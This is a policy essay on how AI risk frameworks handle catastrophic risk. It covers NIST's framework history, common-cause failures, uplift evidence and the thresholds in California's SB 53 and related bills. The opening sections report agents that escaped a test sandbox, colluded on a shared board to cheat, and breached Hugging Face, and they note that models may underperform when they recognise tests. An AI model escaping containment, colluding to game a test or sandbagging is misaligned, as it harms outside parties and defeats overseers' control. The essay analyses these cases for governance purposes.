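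Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, and turned off certain safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents got around the sandbox's controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI described these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

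*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarised an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents, supposed to be working in separate sandboxes, exchanged messages on a shared board in an attempt to cheat. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI missed several chances to notice. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May.

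Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called the breach the most severe activity of this kind it had found from its models.

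This was not a full loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition. The models were running in OpenAI's own test environment, and the company could still shut them down. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they wanted to keep themselves running or gain lasting power. But the earlier judgement that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control now needs qualifying, because by July 2026 models could escape an environment built to contain them, work together in large numbers and attack a real company.

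OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products, which were disabled during the incident, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This is reassuring about those products, but it is unclear how much it says about the risk from internal models, which developers have good reason to test with some safeguards off. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the public could not use. A risk framework that applied only once a company released a model would not have covered the incident.

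Such behaviour could cause a catastrophe only if an agent had access to something many people depend on and people could not stop it in time. An agent working around an obstacle in a hospital network might disable a system it did not recognise as important, even with no hostile goal. The 700 agents at OpenAI show how many agents can be involved. If a company runs one model as hundreds of agents, the same mistake may occur hundreds of times before people understand the first one.

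Tests may give too little warning of dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a model that recognises a trial of biological misuse uplift might give worse help than it could, and a weak result would then be falsely reassuring.

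### One defect in many products

Power engineers avoid relying on a single safeguard, but a shared defect can disable two at once. Suppose the power company has one program that checks every command from its grid controller and another that watches the grid and reverses harmful switching. Each fails once in every 1,000 times the company needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is:

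1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each program's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a defect in software they share. The chance of a joint failure from that cause alone is:

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

The other 95% of failures still coincide by chance now and then, but this adds less than one in a million. The two programs therefore fail together about once in 20,000 times, some fifty times as often as the first calculation suggested. The 5% is an invented figure, but the same reasoning applies to any share. It also shows that the usual ways of improving safety do less than one might expect:

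| Safeguards | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing once in 1,000 times; 5% of failures shared | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two, each failing once in 10,000 times; 5% shared | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Three, each failing once in 1,000 times; 5% shared by all three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two, each failing once in 1,000 times; 0.5% shared | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 167,000 |

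A third safeguard adds almost no protection here, because the shared cause disables it too. Reducing what the safeguards have in common helps about as much as making each of them ten times as reliable.

Foundation models make it more likely that separate systems will fail for the same reason. A company might buy its controller from one supplier and its checking program from another without knowing that both suppliers had adapted the same model. If the model misreads a certain pattern of sensor data, the controller may give a bad command and the checking program may approve it. Adapting a model to a new task can leave such a flaw in place.

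The same problem arises between companies. Suppose 40 power companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of their controller failing badly. Together they will average one failure every 25 years, whether or not the controllers have anything in common. If the failures are independent, it is extremely unlikely that more than a few will ever happen in the same year. If every failure comes from one shared defect, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 40 controllers will fail at once. Neighbouring grids could not then help each other, and the outages could cascade into other services. A regulator that measured only the average number of failures per company would see no difference between these cases.

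The OpenAI incident is some evidence that copies of a model can go wrong together, but the agents were also communicating, so the effect of a shared defect cannot be isolated. The best other evidence comes from conventional software, such as the Microsoft outage of November 2026. No foundation model is known to have failed in this way across a country's infrastructure.

One discovery shows how a single weakness can affect many systems that otherwise have little in common. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

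That makes them a very broad common cause of failure. Two banks may buy their security software from rival firms and still be vulnerable to the same attack if both products use the same mathematical method. Engineers cannot fix a flaw in the method by correcting one firm's code, so every organisation that relies on it has to switch to a different one. The companies support a faster move to NIST's newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch, once several years away, to the first half of 2027.

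The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported that three US federal bodies, including the NSA, had found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, but both could be true if the weaknesses are hard to exploit now but endanger information that must stay secret for years.

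Neither company has named the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell how many systems are at risk or whether they include the ones utilities use to authenticate remote commands. AI did not cause the existing flaw, and the companies gave defenders time to act by finding it early. But two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others with similar models could find them too, and some might keep them secret.

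### How much the models add

A common objection to these warnings is that a model adds little to what people can already find or do. Textbooks and scientific papers describe dangerous viruses, and criminals were hacking companies long before chatbots existed. On this view, a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the difference between the harm expected with it and without it. If someone could have found the same answer with a search engine, blocking the model from giving it would inconvenience legitimate scientists without protecting anyone.

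The comparison is sensible, and the early evidence on biology supported the objection. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND Corporation experiment with models from summer 2023, in which teams with AI produced biological attack plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. The 2025 laboratory trial also found no significant difference in how many people finished. The Amazon study confirmed a material benefit for only one of the four weapon types.

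Newer work has weakened the objection for knowledge and planning. Novices who use models are four times as accurate as novices with the internet, so the models probably do more than repeat what a search engine would find. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that part of the poor result came from errors that later models no longer make. But nobody has shown that models greatly help novices with the complete physical task, and the scores on planning whole experiments suggest that even strong 2026 models would often mislead them.

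Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that society should not rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The 2025 trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which experts had expected to be difficult. But about 93% of all the novices without AI failed to complete the full sequence, so inexperience still seems to stop most people.

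Most of these trials also studied novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. There are fewer such people than complete beginners, but they may be a greater concern because they also start much closer to being able to do harm.

The choice of baseline can hide a growing risk. The Beam trial compared a new model with one that people could already use. This is a reasonable way to judge the effect of releasing one more model, but it cannot by itself show how much either model adds to an internet search. Suppose each of five successive models makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each developer could describe its own contribution as small, yet the chance of success would have risen to about two and a half times its original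 level. Evaluators of a risk framework should therefore check whether it compares a new model with models already available or with a world without such models.

For cyberattacks, the objection holds for the techniques used but not for the labour required. Dragos found nothing new in the methods used against the Mexican water utility, and a skilled team could have done the same without AI, but the attacker may not have had one. Risk increases when an attack that used to require several specialists requires only one person with an AI subscription, even if every step is old. The cryptography findings are stronger evidence against the objection, because AI helped expert researchers discover weaknesses that the US government treated as new.

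Loss of control calls for a different comparison. No human attacker was planning to break into Hugging Face by other means, so the attack would not have happened without the models. For common-cause failure, the alternative to a foundation model is usually other software, which can also spread one defect to thousands of organisations. The added risk depends on whether foundation models replace many different programs with a few shared ones, and on how much authority operators give them.

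## Whether a framework should name catastrophic risk

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by either route, so someone drafting a risk framework could choose not to mention catastrophic risk. A general instruction to find and manage the most important risks would surely still cover it. Supporters of naming it say that organisations following such an instruction tend to overlook the worst cases. Opponents worry about how naming it would affect the other risks on the list. NIST faced this choice while drafting its framework between 2021 and 2023, and the public comments from that period contain most of the arguments for naming catastrophic risk.

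### What commenters asked NIST for

In a 2021 submission, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked NIST to consider catastrophic risks explicitly. Baum gave three sources of these risks: AI in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure, very advanced systems such as foundation models, and deliberate misuse. Baum also recommended that organisations count losses to society as well as their own, and examine the full range of important scenarios, not only the most likely ones.

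Baum also wanted organisations to consider future systems, because a framework based only on current AI would miss new dangers. For example, a framework written around GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, would have been little help with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Baum recommended that organisations update their risk analyses at least once a year, at key stages of a system's life, or whenever new information appeared.

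The submission acknowledged that many developers cannot accurately estimate the probability or consequences of an event that has never happened. Baum suggested that they might be better at judging specific factors that affect the risk. For the grid controller, these could include whether it can open circuit breakers without approval, how many other utilities use the same model, and whether staff can still run the grid by hand. An organisation can therefore name a catastrophic risk and start work on it without a numerical estimate.

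Six researchers at UC Berkeley (2021) asked NIST to cover global catastrophes alongside threats to democracy, security, human rights and wellbeing. They wrote that organisations overlook catastrophes because such events often seem very unlikely or outside the organisation's direct responsibility, money for risk work is limited, and there is less standard guidance for rare events than for common ones.

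They also warned against assessing only the uses a designer intends. A firm that sells a model for drafting contracts would find nothing catastrophic in that use, even if the same model could help someone plan a biological attack. The researchers proposed that organisations assess how many different tasks a system could do and investigate the most general systems in more depth. They wanted NIST to encourage organisations to entirely avoid systems whose risks to rights, values or safety were unacceptable.

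NIST's Concept Paper of December 2021 advised organisations to consider "the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" of AI, and the need to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned (acting as people intend). The Initial Draft of March 2022 omitted the passage.

In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) called catastrophic risk the most important thing missing from the draft and asked NIST to restore the passage. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, also asked NIST to emphasize unlikely, high-impact outcomes.

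Schuett and Anderljung pointed out that NIST already used the word "catastrophic" elsewhere. The impact scale in its 2012 guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, includes "catastrophic adverse effects." The word can therefore fit into an ordinary standard, but the guide uses it for much smaller events. One of its examples of a severe or catastrophic effect is a major financial loss, which a single company could suffer without any wider harm. A framework that borrowed the word without specifying who the catastrophe would affect would not have met Baum's request.

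### Why a general duty can miss the tail

Suppose the power company is comparing two hazards. Its demand forecasts have a 10% chance each year of going badly wrong, which would cost the company $10 million. A flaw in its grid controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a long regional blackout, which would cost society $100 billion. The company can lose no more than the $500 million in assets it owns.

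Its risk team could rank the hazards in several ways:

| Ranking method | Bad forecast | Regional blackout | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly likelihood | 10% | 0.01% | Forecast |
| Likelihood score × severity score, each from 1 to 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Forecast |
| Expected yearly loss to the company | $1 million | $50,000 | Forecast |
| Expected yearly loss to society | $1 million | $10 million | Blackout |

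Only the last method ranks the blackout first. A company using any of the others could honestly report that it was managing its most important risks. If it had money to address only one hazard, it would fix the forecasts and leave the blackout risk unaddressed.

The scoring method is misleading because it appears to take severity into account. In this example, the highest severity score covers every loss above $100 million, so a $100 billion blackout gets the same score of 5 as a loss just over $100 million. The blackout's low likelihood score then moves it down the list.

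Requiring companies to rank hazards by expected loss to society would fix this example without the framework mentioning catastrophe, but the team can rank only the hazards it has thought of. If it starts from its own incident records, it will find many bad forecasts and no regional blackouts. An explicit question about catastrophes makes the team look for events that its records do not contain.

A company that named the blackout as a risk but counted only its own $50,000 a year would still have little reason to prevent it, so Baum's requests depend on each other.

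A voluntary framework gives a company only weak reasons to address catastrophic risk. The Berkeley researchers suggested reminding organisations that a disaster could damage their reputation, but they thought it would be very difficult to protect society through voluntary guidance. They proposed combining it with other measures, such as audits, or certification before deployment in high-risk settings. Schuett and Anderljung feared that some organisations would treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise, especially for unlikely risks, and recommended internal audits to check whether it was working.

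Although NIST cannot enforce its guidance, the wording has some practical importance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) pointed out that insurers or courts may expect companies to use the guidance as part of taking due care in high-stakes settings. If they did, a company that had ignored a danger named in the guidance would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

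### What NIST adopted

The first full version of the framework, published in January 2023, did name catastrophic risk. NIST listed it as an example of an unacceptable level of risk, along with imminent significant harm and severe harm already happening. In these cases, NIST advised organisations to stop building and using the system, "in a safe manner", until they had the risks under control.

This is stronger than the Concept Paper in one respect, because it tells organisations to act rather than only consider the problem. It also applies during development, so it covers unreleased models, such as the one behind most of OpenAI's escaped agents.

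But the instruction to stop development takes effect only once someone has found a catastrophic risk, so a company that never considers regional blackouts won't conclude that it should stop because of one. The Concept Paper encouraged organisations to look for unlikely events with severe consequences, a step the power company's risk team would otherwise miss.

The advice to stop when catastrophic risks are "present" is difficult to apply because almost any powerful model has a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. If any such chance counts, every developer of these models should stop. Otherwise, each developer has to decide how large a chance is substantial, and some have strong commercial reasons to continue.

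Other guidance has tried to add detail. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote guidance on AI events with very high or catastrophic consequences for society, and revised it a month after NIST published its framework. In early 2025, NIST sought comments on a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", which have dangerous as well as legitimate uses. The second draft included more advice for other companies in the AI supply chain, but was still written mainly for developers.

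The main framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is now under revision. A notice in the online edition says that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice does not list catastrophic risk for removal.

NIST's draft of version 2.0 was still open for comment in December 2026, so the 2023 version remained the latest final text. The draft's new title only changes the vocabulary and is not evidence of a greater focus on catastrophe. A better test will be whether the final version keeps the sentence about stopping, and whether it includes an instruction for organisations to search for catastrophic risks. The earlier passage disappeared between drafts about three months apart, so the December draft does not settle either question.

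### Attention to present harms

Some critics argue that a focus on catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is already harming. A hiring program may reject disabled applicants, for example, or a chatbot may encourage someone to harm themselves. Companies have limited staff and money for risk work, so preparing for a disaster that may never happen leaves less for these cases.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-rights non-profit, made a related argument to NIST about generative AI. It warned that organisations will consistently neglect harms to already marginalised communities if they set priorities mainly by the number of people at risk.

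Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 500 deaf applicants each year, who together lose $5 million in wages. A $100 billion catastrophe has a higher expected cost if its yearly probability is above 1 in 20,000, and a $1 trillion catastrophe does if its yearly probability is above 1 in 200,000. Few people could confidently say that a catastrophe was less likely than that, so a company that ranked everything by expected loss might always give catastrophes priority over the harm to deaf applicants.

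This objection does bear on whether to name catastrophic risk, because adding a very large danger to a single ranked list can push every other risk down. A framework can avoid this by setting separate duties that aren't ranked against each other. It can require companies to prevent discrimination, however few people it affects, and also require them to look for catastrophes.

Schuett and Anderljung also proposed considering "optionality", meaning how far a person can choose not to be affected by an AI system. A job applicant usually cannot choose which program an employer uses, and a household cannot easily opt out of the electricity grid. This criterion would give more weight to both the discrimination and the blackout, regardless of how many people were affected.

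Much of the work also overlaps. The Berkeley researchers asked for incident reporting, ways for people to complain, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which can uncover a discriminatory program as well as a dangerous one. They also argued that different harms can make each other worse, citing false information about COVID-19, which affected public health.

Naming catastrophic risk still adds some work, particularly for a small company whose product could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. The Berkeley researchers wanted the check on generality to be quick and inexpensive for most systems, so that only the more general ones would need a longer assessment. A company with a simple program for sorting invoices might need to write only a paragraph. The check should also cover where customers use the program, because a grid controller can be dangerous without being general.

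It is unclear how much attention naming catastrophic risk would divert from present harms. CDT based its concern partly on conversations with people working in AI, who suggested that public interest in generative AI could lead businesses to neglect broader risk management. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what effect mentioning catastrophe would have. The clearest threat to coverage of present harms in NIST's framework was the White House's instruction to delete some of them, which had nothing to do with making room for catastrophic risk.

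### A separate regime for advanced models

CDT mainly argued that organisations should manage generative AI through the same process as other AI, with extra measures where necessary. It said separate frameworks could lead to "piecemeal and fractured organizational approaches" that overlook important risks.

CDT doubted that most organisations had even the basics in place. It cited a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations felt they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risk well. A company that does not know which AI systems it is running, or who is responsible for them, will struggle to manage any risk from them. A specialised framework for advanced models would not solve that problem.

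The power company's grid controller strengthens CDT's case, because rules that apply only to frontier models could miss it, but a general framework that names catastrophic risk would cover it. This objection is therefore about where to put the rules and gives no reason to leave catastrophic risk out of the general process.

People who want a framework to name catastrophic risk do not necessarily want a separate regime. Schuett and Anderljung thought that detailed lists of risks for particular kinds of model belonged in NIST's supplementary guidance, outside the main framework. CDT accepted that general-purpose systems present different problems. A program built to scan CVs may well discriminate but is unlikely to encourage self-harm, while a foundation model could do either.

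Good general management still cannot replace specialised work. A company could have excellent records and well-trained staff and still rank its hazards by likelihood. Some precautions also make sense for only a few developers. Testing whether a model helps novices with virology could be essential for a leading foundation model, but would waste money for a CV scanner. It would be sensible for every organisation to consider catastrophe through a common process, with additional requirements for those whose systems could plausibly cause one. NIST's guidelines on dual-use models would fit this arrangement if developers used them alongside the main framework, but replacing the framework with them would create the problem CDT described.

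### Who gains from the rules

A third group of critics suspects the motives of large AI companies. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that big technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta had its own interest, since it was releasing open models that such rules might restrict.

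Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. It could happen here through the fixed costs of compliance. If a rule requires a safety programme that costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue to comply, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 25%. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety, because it would drive smaller competitors out of the market.

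Voluntary guidance carries less of this danger, but still carries some. If courts and insurers treated NIST's framework as the standard of due care, companies with large legal departments would find it easier than others to show they had followed it.

This is a good reason to be careful about whom the rules cover and what they require. Lawmakers could apply the most expensive duties only to the largest developers, which would remove much of the advantage over start-ups. They would also have to decide what to do about small developers with dangerous models, because a biological weapon made with the help of a small company's model would be just as deadly. Neither problem is a reason to leave catastrophic risk out of a framework.

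The claim that the dangers are speculative is relevant to whether a framework should name them, since it would make little sense to require every organisation to look for something impossible. Some dangers are more speculative than others. The evidence on biological weapons is still mixed, but the 2003 blackout and the attack on Hugging Face happened. These events do not show that a catastrophe is likely, but they justify asking whether one is possible.

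The companies' motives are also less clear than the critics suggest. A large developer might like to discuss distant catastrophes if this drew attention away from discrimination or other harms for which people could already sue it. It might equally prefer a vague framework that never mentioned catastrophe, because it could then decide for itself which risks were worth managing. The requests to NIST described above came from university researchers and non-profits, though a large company could still benefit from their proposals.

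People can also take catastrophic risk seriously while opposing particular rules. The Berkeley researchers listed LeCun among the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles, several of which address catastrophic risks from increasingly capable AI. Other critics of restrictions would rather spend the money on resilience, such as backup power and staff who can run a grid by hand. They too need to say which catastrophes they are preparing for, since a hospital that plans for a four-hour blackout will buy much less fuel than one that plans for two weeks.

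## Defining a catastrophe and deciding which systems are covered

How a framework defines catastrophic risk determines which disasters it covers. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but it recognises only three causes, and ordinary malfunction is not one of them. If an AI grid controller malfunctioned and 80 people died, the law would not treat this as a catastrophe.

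Four invented cases help to compare this law with other texts:

- A power company's narrow AI controller disconnects healthy lines in an ice storm, and 80 people die.
- A frontier model helps a small group make and release a pathogen that kills 300 people.
- Forty utilities use controllers built on one frontier model. A defect in the model makes all of them fail, and three people die at each utility, 120 in total.
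- AI agents running on a frontier model trick a million people into sending them $5,000 each, $5 billion in all.

### Which harms count

The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did one of the things the law lists.

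Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an accident that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would meet the threshold. Summaries sometimes omit serious injuries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, mentions only over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in its opening summary.

The definition applies to developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it covers models that a company uses only internally.

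The financial test covers tangible and intangible property but excludes falls in share value, and it does not mention lost trade or wages. In the 2003 blackout, for example, food that spoiled in freezers was property, but the sales that closed shops lost probably were not. A similar blackout today could cost several billion dollars and still cause less than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths from an infrastructure failure can be hard to count. If a blackout stops someone's home oxygen machine, the death certificate may mention only lung disease. A definition of catastrophe can avoid this problem by counting the loss of the service itself. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) lists "damage to or incapacitation of a critical infrastructure sector" as a harm to the nation. An assessor can then recognise a national blackout as a disaster without first working out how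 many people it killed.

But the guide does not specify how much of a sector has to stop, or for how long. It rates severity in five steps from "very low" to "very high", and puts "severe or catastrophic" effects in the top two. One example it gives is harm to individuals that includes loss of life, so an accident that killed one worker could get the same rating as a blackout that killed 80 people.

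Much like the power company's scoring method, the guide also combines severity with likelihood in a way that gives catastrophes a lower ranking. Any accident expected less than once in ten years gets the lowest likelihood rating, whether it is expected once in 20 years or once in a million years. The guide's tables would rate such an accident a "low" risk even if it were certain to have a catastrophic effect. With several catastrophic effects, it would be "moderate".

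The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the chain of products that depend on the model. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

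This open wording can cover a disaster that nobody predicted, but developers cannot tell from it how bad an outcome has to be to count. A numerical threshold is clearer and easier to enforce, but it is arbitrary at the edge. SB 53 does not cover an explosion that seriously injures 50 people but may cover one that injures 51. This is a limited problem because the law applies to risks before they happen, and few developers could predict the number of casualties that precisely.

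Definitions also have to deal with warning signs that hurt nobody. SB 53 has a separate category, the "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the committee's analysis, this requirement is one of several changes lawmakers made to narrow the bill and address opposition. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one, so it would not qualify as a loss-of-control incident, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without an injury.

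### One incident or accumulated harm

SB 53 requires the harm to arise from a "single incident" but does not define the phrase. In the fraud case, the combined thefts are five times the $1 billion threshold, but if each theft is a separate incident, the largest is only $5,000. A prosecutor could argue that the whole automated campaign is a single incident, and a court would have to decide.

The 40 utilities raise the same problem. If the developer sends out a faulty update and every controller fails within the hour, most people would call that one incident with 120 deaths. But if the defect appears only when ice covers a utility's sensors, and this happens at different times across two winters, the same defect would cause 40 incidents with three deaths each, all far below the threshold.

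*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) adapts NIST's severity scale to deal with such cases. It keeps the scale's five steps and adds a list of factors that could lead to catastrophe for society. These include the potential for correlated failures across critical infrastructure or essential services, and harm that accumulates, as when many small losses add up to a major one. An assessor using this version would have a reason to examine both the 40 utilities and the frauds, but it does not specify how large the total must be.

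A definition of catastrophe should keep some limit on adding harms together. Suppose 500 million people use a model, and each year it contributes to one death for every five million users, or 100 deaths in total, through unrelated errors such as bad medical advice and distracted driving. These deaths matter, but if they made the model catastrophic, most products with enough users would be catastrophic too, and the definition would no longer distinguish the events that need special preparation.

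A drafter could instead add together the harms that one defect or coordinated campaign causes within a fixed period, such as two years. This would include the failures at the 40 utilities and the frauds but leave out the unrelated errors. Investigators would have to show that the failures had a common cause, which is hard when each utility investigates only its own.

### A closed list of causes

Under SB 53, the harm must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

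- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Accidents mostly fall outside this list. A controller that misreads iced sensors is not helping with a weapon or attacking a computer. It is doing the job the company gave it, so it is not evading control either. Its conduct also does not resemble murder, which generally requires an intention to kill or extreme recklessness. A human operator who killed 80 people through carelessness would more likely be charged with manslaughter, which the law does not list.

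New York briefly had wording that might have covered some accidents. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the governor signed in December 2025 set a higher threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, but it included unsupervised conduct by an AI model that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. If a frontier model caused a blackout through conduct that would be grossly negligent in a human, that could have met the test. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's.

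California's list also omits some attacks that people direct. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and help for a human attacker counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. If criminals used a model to attack a city's water supply and approved each step themselves, the attack could kill hundreds of people without meeting the definition. A person directed the AI in the attack on the Mexican water utility, and such cases are much better documented than attacks by models acting alone.

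The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would partly close this gap. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but adds "cyber" to the list of weapons. The bill does not define "cyber weapon". A program written to destroy pumps would presumably qualify, but step-by-step advice on breaking into the pumps' control system might not.

The bill also drops the requirement that help with a weapon be "expert-level"; help qualifies if it is "not publicly available". This could matter when a model helps a novice past a common mistake with advice that any trained biologist would consider basic. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that such advice was not expert-level. The bill would also count any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

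Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, another member, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

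Both texts exclude risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, which resembles the marginal-risk argument. Both require that the information be available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot claim this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot would give the same answer.

People will still argue about the exclusion. Every fact in a plan for making a pathogen might appear in the scientific literature, even if no publication puts the steps in order and removes the mistakes. Deciding whether the scattered facts are "substantially similar" to the plan means answering the same question that researchers try to answer with uplift trials.

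With a closed list, developers know what to test for and are not held responsible for every disaster in which someone happened to use their software. A definition that covered any cause would require developers to consider mines, hospitals and aircraft they know nothing about. But the list in SB 53 reflects the dangers that got the most attention when lawmakers wrote it, which did not include accidents in infrastructure.

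### Coverage by computing power

A coverage clause decides who has duties under a law, whatever its definition of catastrophe. SB 53 applies to a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. To give an idea of the scale, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take:

10^26 / (10,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

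Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is also a rough guide to ability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The EU's AI Act uses the same measure with a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which the same chips would reach in under 12 days.

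Training compute becomes a less reliable measure as training methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing each year to achieve the same ability, after three years they could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with 1.25 × 10^25. The new model would be just as dangerous, but SB 53 would not cover it.

California's law provides only weakly for updating its definitions. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the $1 billion threshold and the list of causes will stay the same unless lawmakers change them.

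The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The official would have to choose the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Raising it would make sense if very large training runs became common and most of the resulting models proved harmless.

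SB 53 may also fail to cover companies that adapt someone else's model. If a supplier turns a frontier model into a grid controller, the result is still a frontier model under the law, because the computing power used in the original training counts toward the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. The supplier used very little, so it is probably not a frontier developer and would have no duties under the law.

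### Coverage by revenue, capability and use

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million. The threshold is meant to avoid burdening small companies, which answers part of the objection that safety rules protect big firms from competition. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are.

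The FRONTIER Act would instead combine revenue with spending on AI development, both measured over three years. A large developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A higher tier, for "very large" developers, would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Three invented companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations, show the difference:

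| Company | Large under SB 53? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer with $600 million in revenue each year, which spent $400 million on AI in three years | Yes | No |
| A start-up with $150 million in revenue over three years, which spent $2 billion on AI | No | Yes |
| A laboratory with $20 million in revenue over three years, which spent $3 billion on AI | No | No |

The most worrying omission is a laboratory that could build a very capable model for its own research before it sells anything. Investors can fund such a company for years. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would still treat it as a frontier developer, but with lighter duties.

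California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. The law's protections for employees who report catastrophic risks already apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

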